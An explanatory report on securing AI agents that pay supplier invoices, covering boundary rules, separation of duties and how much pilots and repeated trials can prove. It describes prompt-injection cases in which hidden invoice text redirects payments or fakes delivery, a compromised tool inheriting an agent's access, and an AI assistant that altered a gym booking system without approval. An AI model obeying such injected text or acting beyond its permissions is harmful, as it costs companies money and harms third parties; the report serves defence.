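# Security assurance for AI agents that carry out transactions, from pilot to production

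## What an autonomous transaction is and what a security review asks

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. The language model, like the one behind a chatbot, takes in text and produces text. Tools connect that text to other software, such as a mailbox, a purchasing system or a bank's payment interface, so that a written request to pay a supplier turns into a payment. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries list memory, outside data sources and planning workflows among an agent's other usual parts.

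Companies normally try an agent in a pilot, a limited trial in which people check its work on selected cases, before they let it run on live business. A security review takes place between the two stages. Security assurance means gathering evidence for that review and using it to argue that the agent will stay within its limits.

Moving agents from pilot to production is hard. In January 2026 NIST (2026), the US standards agency, asked the public for information about securing agents, which it said can affect real-world systems and may be open to hijacking. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns hold back adoption. In finance departments, according to the research firm Gartner (2026), early pilots are most likely to fail because of unclear controls, not poor technology.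 This is an analyst's opinion, not a count of failed pilots, but survey figures seem to support it. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) cites a report in which 67% of finance teams already run AI in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, while 39% have built the operating model to do so at scale. The 67% presumably includes teams whose software only reads invoices, so the share whose AI releases money is probably much smaller.

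### Where approval of each transaction ends

An autonomous transaction is a payment, refund, purchase or similar commitment that an agent executes without a person approving that specific transaction. It is still autonomous if a person approved the agent, the list of suppliers and the monthly budget but nobody looked at the transaction itself before the money left.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, builds its definition on the same point. It defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions by itself, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as banks, exchanges or other agents. It excludes tools that wait for a person to confirm and trading programs that follow fixed rules. Gong's test in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) is instead whether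 the software can initiate or materially shape a transaction under delegated authority. A sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot commit anyone to anything therefore falls outside Gong's definition, while a simple script with access to a wallet may fall inside. The two definitions differ on the script, but both cover a language model that pays bills.

Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy, which look like this in a department that pays invoices:

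- Level 0, advisory. The agent analyses and recommends, and people take every action. A clerk reads the advice and makes the payment.
- Level 1, supervised. The agent executes types of transaction that people approved beforehand, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. It might pay the monthly rent and queue everything else.
- Level 2, delegated. The agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, and people review its work from time to time.
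- Level 3, fully autonomous. People set only high-level goals and constraints. The agent might decide which suppliers to pay early and how much cash to keep.

The survey places the qualitatively new risks at Levels 2 and 3. By the definition above, autonomous transactions begin slightly earlier, since a Level 1 agent that pays the rent without anyone reviewing the payment has already executed one, though it is low-risk. In either case, the security problem begins when a person no longer approves each transaction. A clerk who reviews each proposal may catch a wrong one, but without that review it becomes a wrong payment unless other software stops it.

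### An agent that pays invoices

For example, a company's agent might pay about 1,000 supplier invoices a day. It reads each invoice that arrives by email, looks up the order and the delivery record, and sends a payment request to the bank. Nobody approves individual payments, but the finance team reviews a sample of them every week, so the agent is at Level 2.

The company has given it a boundary, meaning a written set of rules that say which actions the agent may take, with whom, up to what amount and when. There are five:

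- R1: pay only approved payees.
- R2: pay at most €5,000 in any one payment.
- R3: pay at most €20,000 to any one payee in a day.
- R4: make no payment after the company has revoked the agent's access.
- R5: pay only genuine invoices for goods received.

An ordinary program can check R1 to R4 without understanding the invoice. It needs the list of payees, the amount, a running total for each payee and the current status of the agent's access. The rules still need careful wording. The list in R1 has to hold bank accounts, because if "payee" means a supplier's name, a fraudster who gets a new account number entered under a familiar name will pass the check. R2 as written does not stop the agent from paying a €12,000 invoice in three parts of €4,000. R4's reliability depends on when the program checks access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker can exploit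 a stale permission when a system looks up entitlements only at start-up.

R5 needs judgement because the database alone can't establish whether an invoice is genuine or whether the goods came. Matching the invoice to an order and a delivery note helps a great deal, but someone may have forged the note, or signed for forty boxes when thirty arrived. If the invoice says only "spare parts, assorted", even an honest clerk has to guess whether the delivery matches it.

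A violation is an executed action that breaks a boundary rule, whether or not the agent completes its task. An agent that pays a real supplier's correct invoice for €5,600 on time, in a single payment, has completed its task but violated R2. Leaving a valid invoice unpaid is a task failure but breaks no boundary rule. A proposed payment that the bank's software rejects is also not a violation, because it was never executed.

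Outside finance too, an agent can complete its task while breaking rules. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The user got the booking, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change.

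The gym assistant's violation involved no attacker, but other violations start with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as an invoice or a web page, to redirect it. The invoice agent receives both the company's instructions and the supplier's invoice as text, and a language model cannot reliably treat the first as instructions and the second as information only. Someone could send a PDF with a line in white type saying that the supplier has changed banks and that the agent should pay the new account at once. If the agent makes the payment, the sender has caused a violation of R1. A hidden line could also cause the agent to treat goods from an approved supplier as delivered when they were not. That would violate only R5, and every amount and account number would look normal.

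### Average performance and the worst case

A pilot measures how often the agent does the job. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 invoices and get 998 right, so both score 99.8%. One leaves two invoices unpaid, and the suppliers complain. The other sends two payments of €4,900 to a fraudster. A third agent pays 900 invoices correctly and passes the remaining 100 to a clerk because they looked odd. It completes the least work of the three, but a security team may well prefer it because it refers suspicious invoices to a person instead of paying them.

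Reviewers want to know the worst the agent can do, who could make it do that, and how anyone would know it had happened. They can partly answer these questions for the invoice agent from its rules, before anyone runs a test.

R3 caps what one payee can receive in a day, but no rule caps the total. In the worst case, if the company has 300 approved payees, the agent could send out 300 × €20,000 = €6 million in a day, in 1,200 payments of €5,000, without breaking R1, R2, R3 or R4. That is only a fifth more payments than it makes on an ordinary day. A thief would need to control all 300 accounts to profit from this, so a smaller loss is likelier. One dishonest supplier could collect up to €20,000 a day for goods that never came. The total would depend on how soon somebody noticed, and could reach €100,000 in five working days.

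People outside the company could also bring this about, since anyone who can email an invoice can put text in front of the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe another route, through the software around the agent. In their scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of the agent's access, which lets the attacker modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the actions run under the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate and the organisation is slow to discover the attack.

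That scenario is invented, but it shows why a good pilot doesn't reassure a reviewer. The procurement agent could have handled every pilot case perfectly, because its weakness was in permissions that nobody had a reason to test during honest use.

A reviewer who asks about the worst case wants a known limit on the damage an agent can do, which is a weaker demand than perfect behaviour. Companies treat human clerks the same way. They don't demand proof that a clerk with access to the bank will never do terrible things, but they limit what the clerk can sign for and make sure somebody else would see a theft. Gong calls the aim "bounded autonomy" and argues that the economic value lies in widening the set of actions a company can safely delegate. On that view, a company needs a firm limit before it can hand over the job at all.

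### What changes when the agent handles money

Some of an agent's mistakes are easy to fix. If it drafts a poor email, someone can rewrite it. In finance, Gong notes, a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes rights and obligations as soon as it takes effect. A company can ask its bank to recall a transfer, but by then the recipient may have moved the money on. Mao and colleagues regard this irreversibility as one of the things that language-model security researchers tend to miss when they treat finance as just another application.

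Financial agents also attract attacks because, as the same survey points out, an attacker who uses prompt injection can profit directly from the manipulated transaction. Quite small sums are enough to attract many people. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a live banking agent that was opened to the public with a prize pool of $6,500. In 1,128 sessions, people made 4,371 attempts to get money out of it, nearly all of them in the first week. The prize invited those attempts, so the count doesn't predict how many a company's own agent would face. But the invoice agent can lose more than $6,500 in a morning, which gives attackers a reason to try even without a contest.

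Speed also limits human review. A thousand payments over an eight-hour day come to one every 29 seconds, which leaves a person little time to read an invoice, let alone question it. If something goes wrong, the software can send payments much faster. In the trade press, PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) presents the argument that the costliest fraud control is becoming the one that works perfectly but a few seconds too late. For the invoice agent, a weekly sample can therefore reveal a theft but not prevent one.

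Liability is the least settled of these matters. The company may have bought its model from one firm, its invoice reader from another and its payment connection from a third. The six agencies warn that when several components or agents contribute to a decision, it becomes hard to establish which of them caused a wrong payment and who should be held responsible. According to Gong, the parties would need to know afterwards who authorised the action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent selected, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the whole transaction.

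The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices and evaluation methods mature. Read strictly, that advice would rule out an agent that pays suppliers. A company could reply that rules like R2 and R3 make small payments to known suppliers low-risk, but that argument depends on whether the rules hold under attack.

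### Least privilege and separation of duties

Security teams approach this problem with two principles much older than language models. Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that such principles still apply to agents, though they will need adapting.

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access that its task requires. The invoice agent has to read invoices, orders and delivery records, and to request payments. It does not need to add payees, change a supplier's bank details, raise its own limits or delete logs. An agent without those permissions cannot misuse them, even if someone writes an invoice to trick it. Permissions tend to accumulate as people add tools and tasks, so they need to be checked again after launch.

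Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no person or program can complete it alone. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces the wording of a US government security control intended to reduce the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", meaning that a wrongdoer should need an accomplice. Under the same control, the people who administer access should not also administer the audit.

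Agents strain this principle because their appeal is that they handle a job from end to end. An agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines controls that companies used to spread over several people into one identity. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) argues that the main risk of finance agents is their authority, not their tendency to make things up. Hopper, in *Regulators Across the Globe Aligning on AI Policy*, a practitioner's newsletter, gives the rule for payments that a system that processes a transaction and routes it for payment cannot also approve and release it. He adds that automation makes a breach of this rule harder to spot, since a process looks tidy when a single agent does every step, and the missing reviewer is discovered only when an auditor looks for one.

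The invoice agent comes close to breaking Hopper's rule because nobody approves its individual payments. The company can keep people in control of the payee list and have separate software release the money. Having a second agent approve the first one's work would add less protection than it seems to, at least if both run on the same model and read the same invoice, because a hidden instruction that fools one may fool the other.

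A reviewer who wants to know whether such arrangements work can draw on six kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers about the invoice agent |
| --- | --- |
| Pilots and repeated trials | How often does it pay the right supplier the right amount, and does it do so every time? |
| Attack tests | How often can someone who is trying make it break a rule? |
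| Enforced limits, applied by a gate (a program outside the model that checks each proposed action) | Which payments cannot go out, whatever the model proposes? |
| Signed authorisations, or mandates | What did the company authorise the agent to pay, and can others verify it? |
| Audit trails | What did the agent do, on whose authority and with what result? |
| Field reports | What has gone wrong where organisations already run such agents? |

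## Pilots and repeated trials

A pilot usually gives a security team its first evidence about an agent. Suppose the company tried the invoice agent for six weeks on 20 of its 300 suppliers. The agent paid 600 invoices, a clerk looked at every payment request before it reached the bank, and nobody found a breach of R1 to R5. In production, the agent will make 1,000 payments a day that nobody approves. What a reviewer can conclude about those payments depends on how closely the pilot resembled production, and on how much 600 clean cases can establish even when the resemblance is close.

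### How a pilot differs from production

Companies tend to start with easy cases. The 20 suppliers probably send typed invoices with matching order numbers, while the other 280 may include a firm that bills in dollars and a carpenter who photographs a handwritten note. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that test cases have to be statistically representative of the inputs the software will receive in use. They added that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. A good result with the 20 suppliers is therefore only limited evidence of how the agent will handle the other 280.

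People also catch errors during a pilot. If the clerk had stopped four wrong payment requests, the pilot report would still show no violations, because none of the four reached the bank. The clean record would reflect the work of both the agent and the clerk. *READY or Not* (2026) bases its evaluation method on this point. It measures the reliability of an agent combined with its human reviewers, and how much review they need to reach a given target. To assess the agent alone, the company has to record what the agent proposed before the clerk reviewed it.

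Many companies keep human reviewers after the pilot. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents, found that the teams got their reliability from the design of the system around the model. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises that survey, reports that 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. These figures are a year old, and agents now take on longer tasks. Still, the successful deployments a vendor cites may rely on people to check the agent's work.

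Tools are more likely to stay unchanged during a six-week pilot than over six years in production. During the pilot, nobody upgrades the purchasing system or renames a field in the bank's interface. Even a change in computing resources can affect an agent's performance. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from the AI developer Anthropic, reports a gap of 6 percentage points on a coding benchmark between the set-ups with the most and least computing resources.

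A low-volume pilot with one copy of the agent could also run for years without revealing faults that occur when payments overlap. At 20 payments a day, two payments to the same supplier seldom overlap. At 1,000 a day, the company may run several copies of the agent, and two of them may check a supplier's running total at the same moment. If the supplier has already received €15,000 that day, each copy correctly calculates that a €5,000 payment is within the limit, both pay, and the total of €25,000 breaks R3.

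Finally, a pilot meets few attackers, since hardly anyone outside the company knows that software is reading the invoices.

A longer pilot with harder cases would narrow these gaps but not close them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent could take, because developers build agents to choose their own steps. Thorough tests of multi-step behaviour also cost more than most companies can afford. The paper concludes that people should supervise agents while they run, but this is hard when an agent makes a payment every 29 seconds.

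### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can pay an invoice correctly in one run and mishandle an identical invoice in the next, because language models work partly at random. Running each task only once can't show this variation. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on one benchmark and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run selected. Some variation remained at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next word.

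Researchers summarise repeated runs with two similarly named metrics. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent handles a certain invoice correctly 95% of the time and its runs are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs is 1 − 0.05⁸, or almost 1. Its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66.

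Pass@k suits tasks where someone can try several times and keep the best result, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. A company can't send eight payments and keep the best one, so pass^k is the relevant measure for the invoice agent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual way to estimate both pass^k and pass@k from a limited number of runs. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and nine of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 20%. The estimate of pass@8 from the same ten runs is 100%. The method assumes one attempt does not alter the conditions for the next, so a tester would have to restore the purchasing database after every run. Otherwise,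 the second run would start with an invoice the first had already marked as paid.

The two measures can give very different results on business tasks. *Bank-World* (2026) gave three models 25 banking tasks, eight times each. The Grok model passed 20 tasks at least once but only one all eight times. The Gemini model passed 19 at least once and none all eight times, while the Opus model passed 17 at least once and six all eight times. A buyer who looked only at pass@8, the share of tasks passed at least once in eight attempts, would choose Grok and rank Opus last.

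*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 tasks from business workflows 20 times each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of them at least once, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row averaged 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs, at 58.31%, and second on 20 successes in a row, at 46.89%.

Pass^k can't be calculated from the single-run rate alone, because tasks differ in difficulty. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single runs. If every task were equally hard, it would pass all eight runs on about 5% of tasks (0.69⁸). The measured figure was 44%, so the model must pass some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single runs, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on none.

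This difference matters because a company can plan around failures that are confined to one type of transaction. If the agent always fails on invoices in foreign currency, a clerk can handle those, but if it fails on a random one in twenty, the clerk would have to check all of them. However, pass^k counts every failure equally, whether the agent left an invoice unpaid or paid a fraudster.

### A study of reliability in 15 models

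*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with a total of twelve metrics. The Princeton University team based them on how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability.

| Dimension | Metrics | What they would reveal about the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of resources | Whether the same invoice gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost |
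| Robustness | Tool faults; changed data formats; reworded instructions | Whether a bank timeout or a new date format causes mistakes |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | Whether its stated confidence helps a clerk to find the doubtful payments |
| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database and carries out actions such as refunds and booking changes. The team used τ-bench's airline tasks, which are closer to paying invoices than GAIA's questions are.

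Each model ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then varied the conditions:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction in five ways with the same meaning, including the typos and abbreviations that real users type.
- A program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into calls to tools, with a probability of 0.2 per call.
- Another program changed the format of data and the names of fields, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM".
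- After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100.
- GPT-4o read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken any of a list of rules, and how serious the breach was.

Outcome consistency is the metric closest to pass^k. For T tasks, where pₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeeded, the formula is:

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed. With five runs, four successes give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04.

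The formula gives consistent failure the same score as consistent success because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. For example, two invoice agents might both succeed 95% of the time. The first pays the same 95 of 100 test invoices correctly on every run and always fails on the other five, so it scores 1. The second has a 95% chance of paying each invoice correctly on any run, and over many runs it scores (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. The metric therefore distinguishes an agent whose failures a clerk can learn to expect from one that could fail on any invoice. An agent that never paid anything would also get a perfect score, so the metric needs to be reported with a success rate.

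#### What the study found

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low in all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run.

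The models coped well with faults and changed formats but varied widely in how they responded to reworded instructions. The result on faults is weaker than it looks. In the paper's pseudocode, the test program automatically retries a faulted call up to three times, with recovery chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, so all three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the experiment followed that code, only about 2% of calls ended in an error that the agent had to deal with.

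Recent models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, and the Claude models were particularly accurate. But on GAIA, models had not become much better at telling which tasks they had got wrong, and some of the newest had become worse. An invoice agent with this weakness might correctly report that it gets 95% of invoices right, yet be unable to identify the 5% that a clerk should review.

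The safety results were the most encouraging. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most breaches were of low or moderate severity. On τ-bench, the most common violation across all models was a wrong amount, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. This is a problem for companies that rely on caps. If the invoice agent pays €480 on an invoice for €430, the payment passes R1 to R4, and only a check against the invoice would catch it.

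#### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers leave safety out because violations are rare and the harm lies in the worst cases. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get a high average. They report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so good scores on the other measures cannot offset any decline in safety.

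The separate safety score can be the same for agents that pose very different risks. It equals 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks. At 1,000 payments a day, the first makes 40 small errors, while the second might send ten payments to a thief. A security team should ask for the two components, then for the list of violations.

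#### How far the results reach

The customer-service results come from 26 airline tasks in τ-bench. The benchmark originally had 50, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys, so the team kept only the ones that had passed verification. Without the faulty tasks, the agents looked noticeably more accurate and better calibrated, so some of their apparent unreliability had come from errors in the benchmark.

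The violation counts depend on GPT-4o's reading of the records, which may be wrong. Each benchmark used a single scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools, and another might give different results. The paper also warns that running at temperature zero may overstate the consistency of agents that use a higher setting in practice. The study excluded deliberate attacks, so the low violation rates apply only to agents that were not under attack.

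Repeated trials would be unnecessary for a model that always succeeded, since it would also be perfectly consistent. The paper acknowledges this but notes that current models are far from perfect accuracy. Later results support this so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model tested in the paper, dropped from 69% to 44% over eight runs in *FinancialAuditBench*.

The authors suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production, with a higher bar for agents that act autonomously. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous agent. They also caution that developers can optimise for such scores without removing the underlying faults.

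### What a trial without violations proves

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues did not use this definition because, for a general-purpose agent, nobody can say exactly what counts as a failure, which tasks will arrive or what the conditions will be. The definition is easier to apply to an invoice agent, because its boundary defines a violation and last year's invoices are a fair guide to next year's. The company can therefore ask the classical question of how high the violation rate could still be after n payments without a violation.

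Let p be the probability that any one payment breaks a rule, and suppose that payments are independent. The probability that a single payment is clean is 1 − p, and the probability that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

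For the pilot's 600 payments, the bound is 3/600, or 0.5%. At 1,000 payments a day, this allows up to five violations a day. If each one sent €5,000 to a fraudster, the company would lose €25,000 a day, even though the pilot had no violations.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true violation rate may be zero. But an agent with a violation rate of 0.1% would also have a 55% chance of completing 600 payments without a violation (0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55), and it would break a rule about once a day in production.

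| Payments, all clean | Time needed at 1,000 a day | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this still allows at 1,000 a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | Under a day | 0.5% | 5 a day |
| 3,000 | 3 days | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 30 days | 0.01% | 1 in 10 days |
| 300,000 | 10 months | 0.001% | 1 in 100 days |
| 3,000,000 | Over 8 years | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 in 1,000 days |

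A pilot can achieve the bounds in the upper rows. A month at full volume under close watch would lower the bound to one violation in ten days, which a company might accept for small payments. No pilot could achieve the bound in the last row. Higher confidence requires still more tests. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million clean tests as the requirement for a bound of one in a million at 99% confidence, because ln 0.01 is about −4.61.

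A record counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a violation. For R5, that depends on people who compare invoices with goods, and they miss some violations. If they catch only half, the chance of an apparently clean record is (1 − p/2)ⁿ and the bound on p doubles to 6/n. For the pilot, that is 1%, or ten violations a day. Checking only a weekly sample would give a still weaker bound, since unchecked payments don't count towards n.

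If one of n payments is a violation, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 4.7/n. For 600 payments, a single violation therefore raises the bound from 0.5% to 0.8%. The company would need about 950 payments in total, with no second violation, to get back to 0.5%. This assumes it leaves the agent unchanged, which few companies would do after a wrong payment.

### Older results on the limits of testing

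Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. They calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system should expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years.

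Littlewood and Strigini instead calculated how likely a system with a clean record is to keep running without failure. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees the system run without failure for a time t₀, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so after a thousand hours without failure, the observer should give even odds on another thousand.

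If we count payments instead of hours, 600 clean payments give a 50% chance that the next 600 will be clean. The first full day of production brings 1,000 payments, and the chance that all of them will be clean is 600/1,600, or 37.5%. This figure is pessimistic, because reviewers usually know something else about the agent. But Littlewood and Strigini show that to claim a median of a million hours to failure after only a thousand hours of testing, an observer must already have believed, from such other knowledge, in something close to a million hours before the test began.

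Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing continues, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In one set of data from testing a command and control system, the mean time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054, a little under fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

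These results need not discourage a company too much, because a wrong €400 payment by the invoice agent doesn't endanger lives as an airliner failure can. The agent also receives inputs rarely, and testers can run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testing becomes feasible for such systems, but leave them aside because they do not usually count as real-time systems, the subject of their paper. If the agent takes a minute per invoice, 1,000 copies running in parallel could process 3 million test invoices in 50 hours.

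The company would then have to obtain 3 million invoices that resemble its real ones, and its archive holds only about 365,000 for each year. It could generate the rest, but generated invoices contain only the oddities that somebody thought of. Someone would also have to know the right answer for each invoice. Butler and Finelli note that, for flight software, checking whether the output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

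*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how aviation deals with a shortage of evidence partly by expanding fleets slowly. Flight tests before certification may amount to a thousand flights, far too few to support a claim about the hundred million or more that an aircraft type may eventually make. But at first the regulator only needs confidence in a few aircraft for about six months. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six, and so on.

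A company could expand its agent in the same way, from 20 suppliers to 40 and then to 100. In aviation, however, the way engineers built and checked the software gives good reason to think it may have no faults at all. Without such a reason, a clean record justifies only very small steps. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 600 clean payments justify 95% confidence that the next 30 or so will also be clean. No one can offer a comparable reason to think that a language model that reads whatever suppliers send is faultless, so slow expansion mainly limits how much the company loses before it notices a problem.

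### When cases are not independent

The 3/n bound assumed that every payment was a fresh draw. The pilot's 600 payments came from 20 suppliers, about 30 from each, and invoices from one supplier look much alike. If the agent reads the first one correctly, it will probably read the next 29 correctly too. In the extreme case, where all of a supplier's invoices succeed or fail together, the pilot contains 20 independent observations instead of 600. The upper bound on the share of suppliers whose invoices cause violations is then about 14%, or some 40 of the company's 300. (The shortcut 3/n gives 15%; it is slightly too high for small n.)

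The right figure is somewhere between 0.5% and 14%, and the company can narrow that range by choosing more suppliers with fewer invoices each. Anthropic's *statistical approach to model evals* gives equivalent advice for benchmarks. Several questions about one passage of text yield less information than the same number about different passages, and an analyst who ignores this will report too small a margin of error. Repeated runs of one task have the same problem. In the Princeton study, each model made 130 ordinary runs on the airline tasks, five on each of 26 tasks. A model with no violations in those runs could still have had a violation rate of up to about 2% if all the runs were independent, and up to about 11% if runs of the same task always had the same result.

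Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several causes. The software may receive a run of inputs that it handles badly, as when a self-driving car enters sudden bad weather. Or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. An invoice agent could face the first problem when a large supplier changes its invoice template, and every copy of the agent would be affected at once, since they all run on the same model. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could also face the second. Once it has noted that a certain supplier's deliveries need no checking, every later invoice from that supplier is at risk.

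Salako and Zhao then calculated how much confidence a cautious assessor can draw from a test whose runs might be correlated. They found that assuming independence sometimes does little harm but sometimes makes the conclusion far too optimistic. In some cases, a record with no failures justifies less confidence than one with a few. A long record without failures could mean that the failure rate is low, or that the runs were so similar that the test covered only one kind of situation. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely. A reviewer of the pilot could check for that problem by asking how many different kinds of invoice the 600 included.

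#### Tasks with several steps

Some violations happen only if several things go wrong in sequence. To pay for goods that never arrived, the invoice agent might have to accept a false delivery note, match it to a real order, ignore a difference in quantity and then release the money. A tester can start the agent at each of these steps and check whether it goes wrong there. The meaning of a clean result depends on whether partial progress carries over after a failed attempt.

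*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an AI agent can make at a dangerous task before its test results no longer support the claim that it is unlikely to succeed. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent failed all ten test runs at each step. The tester wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support that claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps the steps it has already passed, the results support the claim for only ten attempts.

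This is because all four unlikely events have to happen in a row when progress is lost between attempts, whereas each has to happen only once, at any time, when progress is kept. In the invoice example, a false delivery note that stays in the system after the agent has refused to pay lets the next attempt start with that step already done. A company can therefore strengthen its evidence by clearing the supporting documents whenever a payment is refused. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that their test does not check one of its main assumptions, that success at a step is no more likely in real use than from the prepared starting points.

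### What a change does to earlier results

All these calculations apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. Companies replace models, edit prompts and add tools, sometimes within weeks, and a supplier may update a model without changing its name. Littlewood and Strigini discussed an older form of this problem, in which a programmer may introduce a new fault while repairing another. They observed that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program seems to be to run it for a long time without failure. If the company edits the agent's instructions after payment 400, a strict reviewer would count only the last 200 clean payments, and the bound would rise from 0.5% to 1.5%.

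That may be too strict for a corrected spelling mistake, but it's hard to say which edits should be exempt. The Princeton results show that rewording instructions alone noticeably changes some models' success.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what a company can still learn from old logs after a change. Their method replays each logged case under the new arrangement up to the first point where the agent would act differently. The log is valid only up to that point, because it doesn't record what would have happened next. The method works only if nothing else has changed and the agent doesn't react to the change itself. When the researchers told an agent in its prompt about a new check on its actions, it gave up on tasks more often than they would have predicted from the old logs.

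Replacing the model almost completely breaks the link between earlier trial records and the agent's current behavior. In one experiment, researchers gave a new model the logged inputs from 99 cases, and it did not reproduce any of them from start to finish. The original model reproduced them all. The new model was not necessarily worse, since a different route may be just as safe, but the old records could no longer show whether it handled any of the cases safely.

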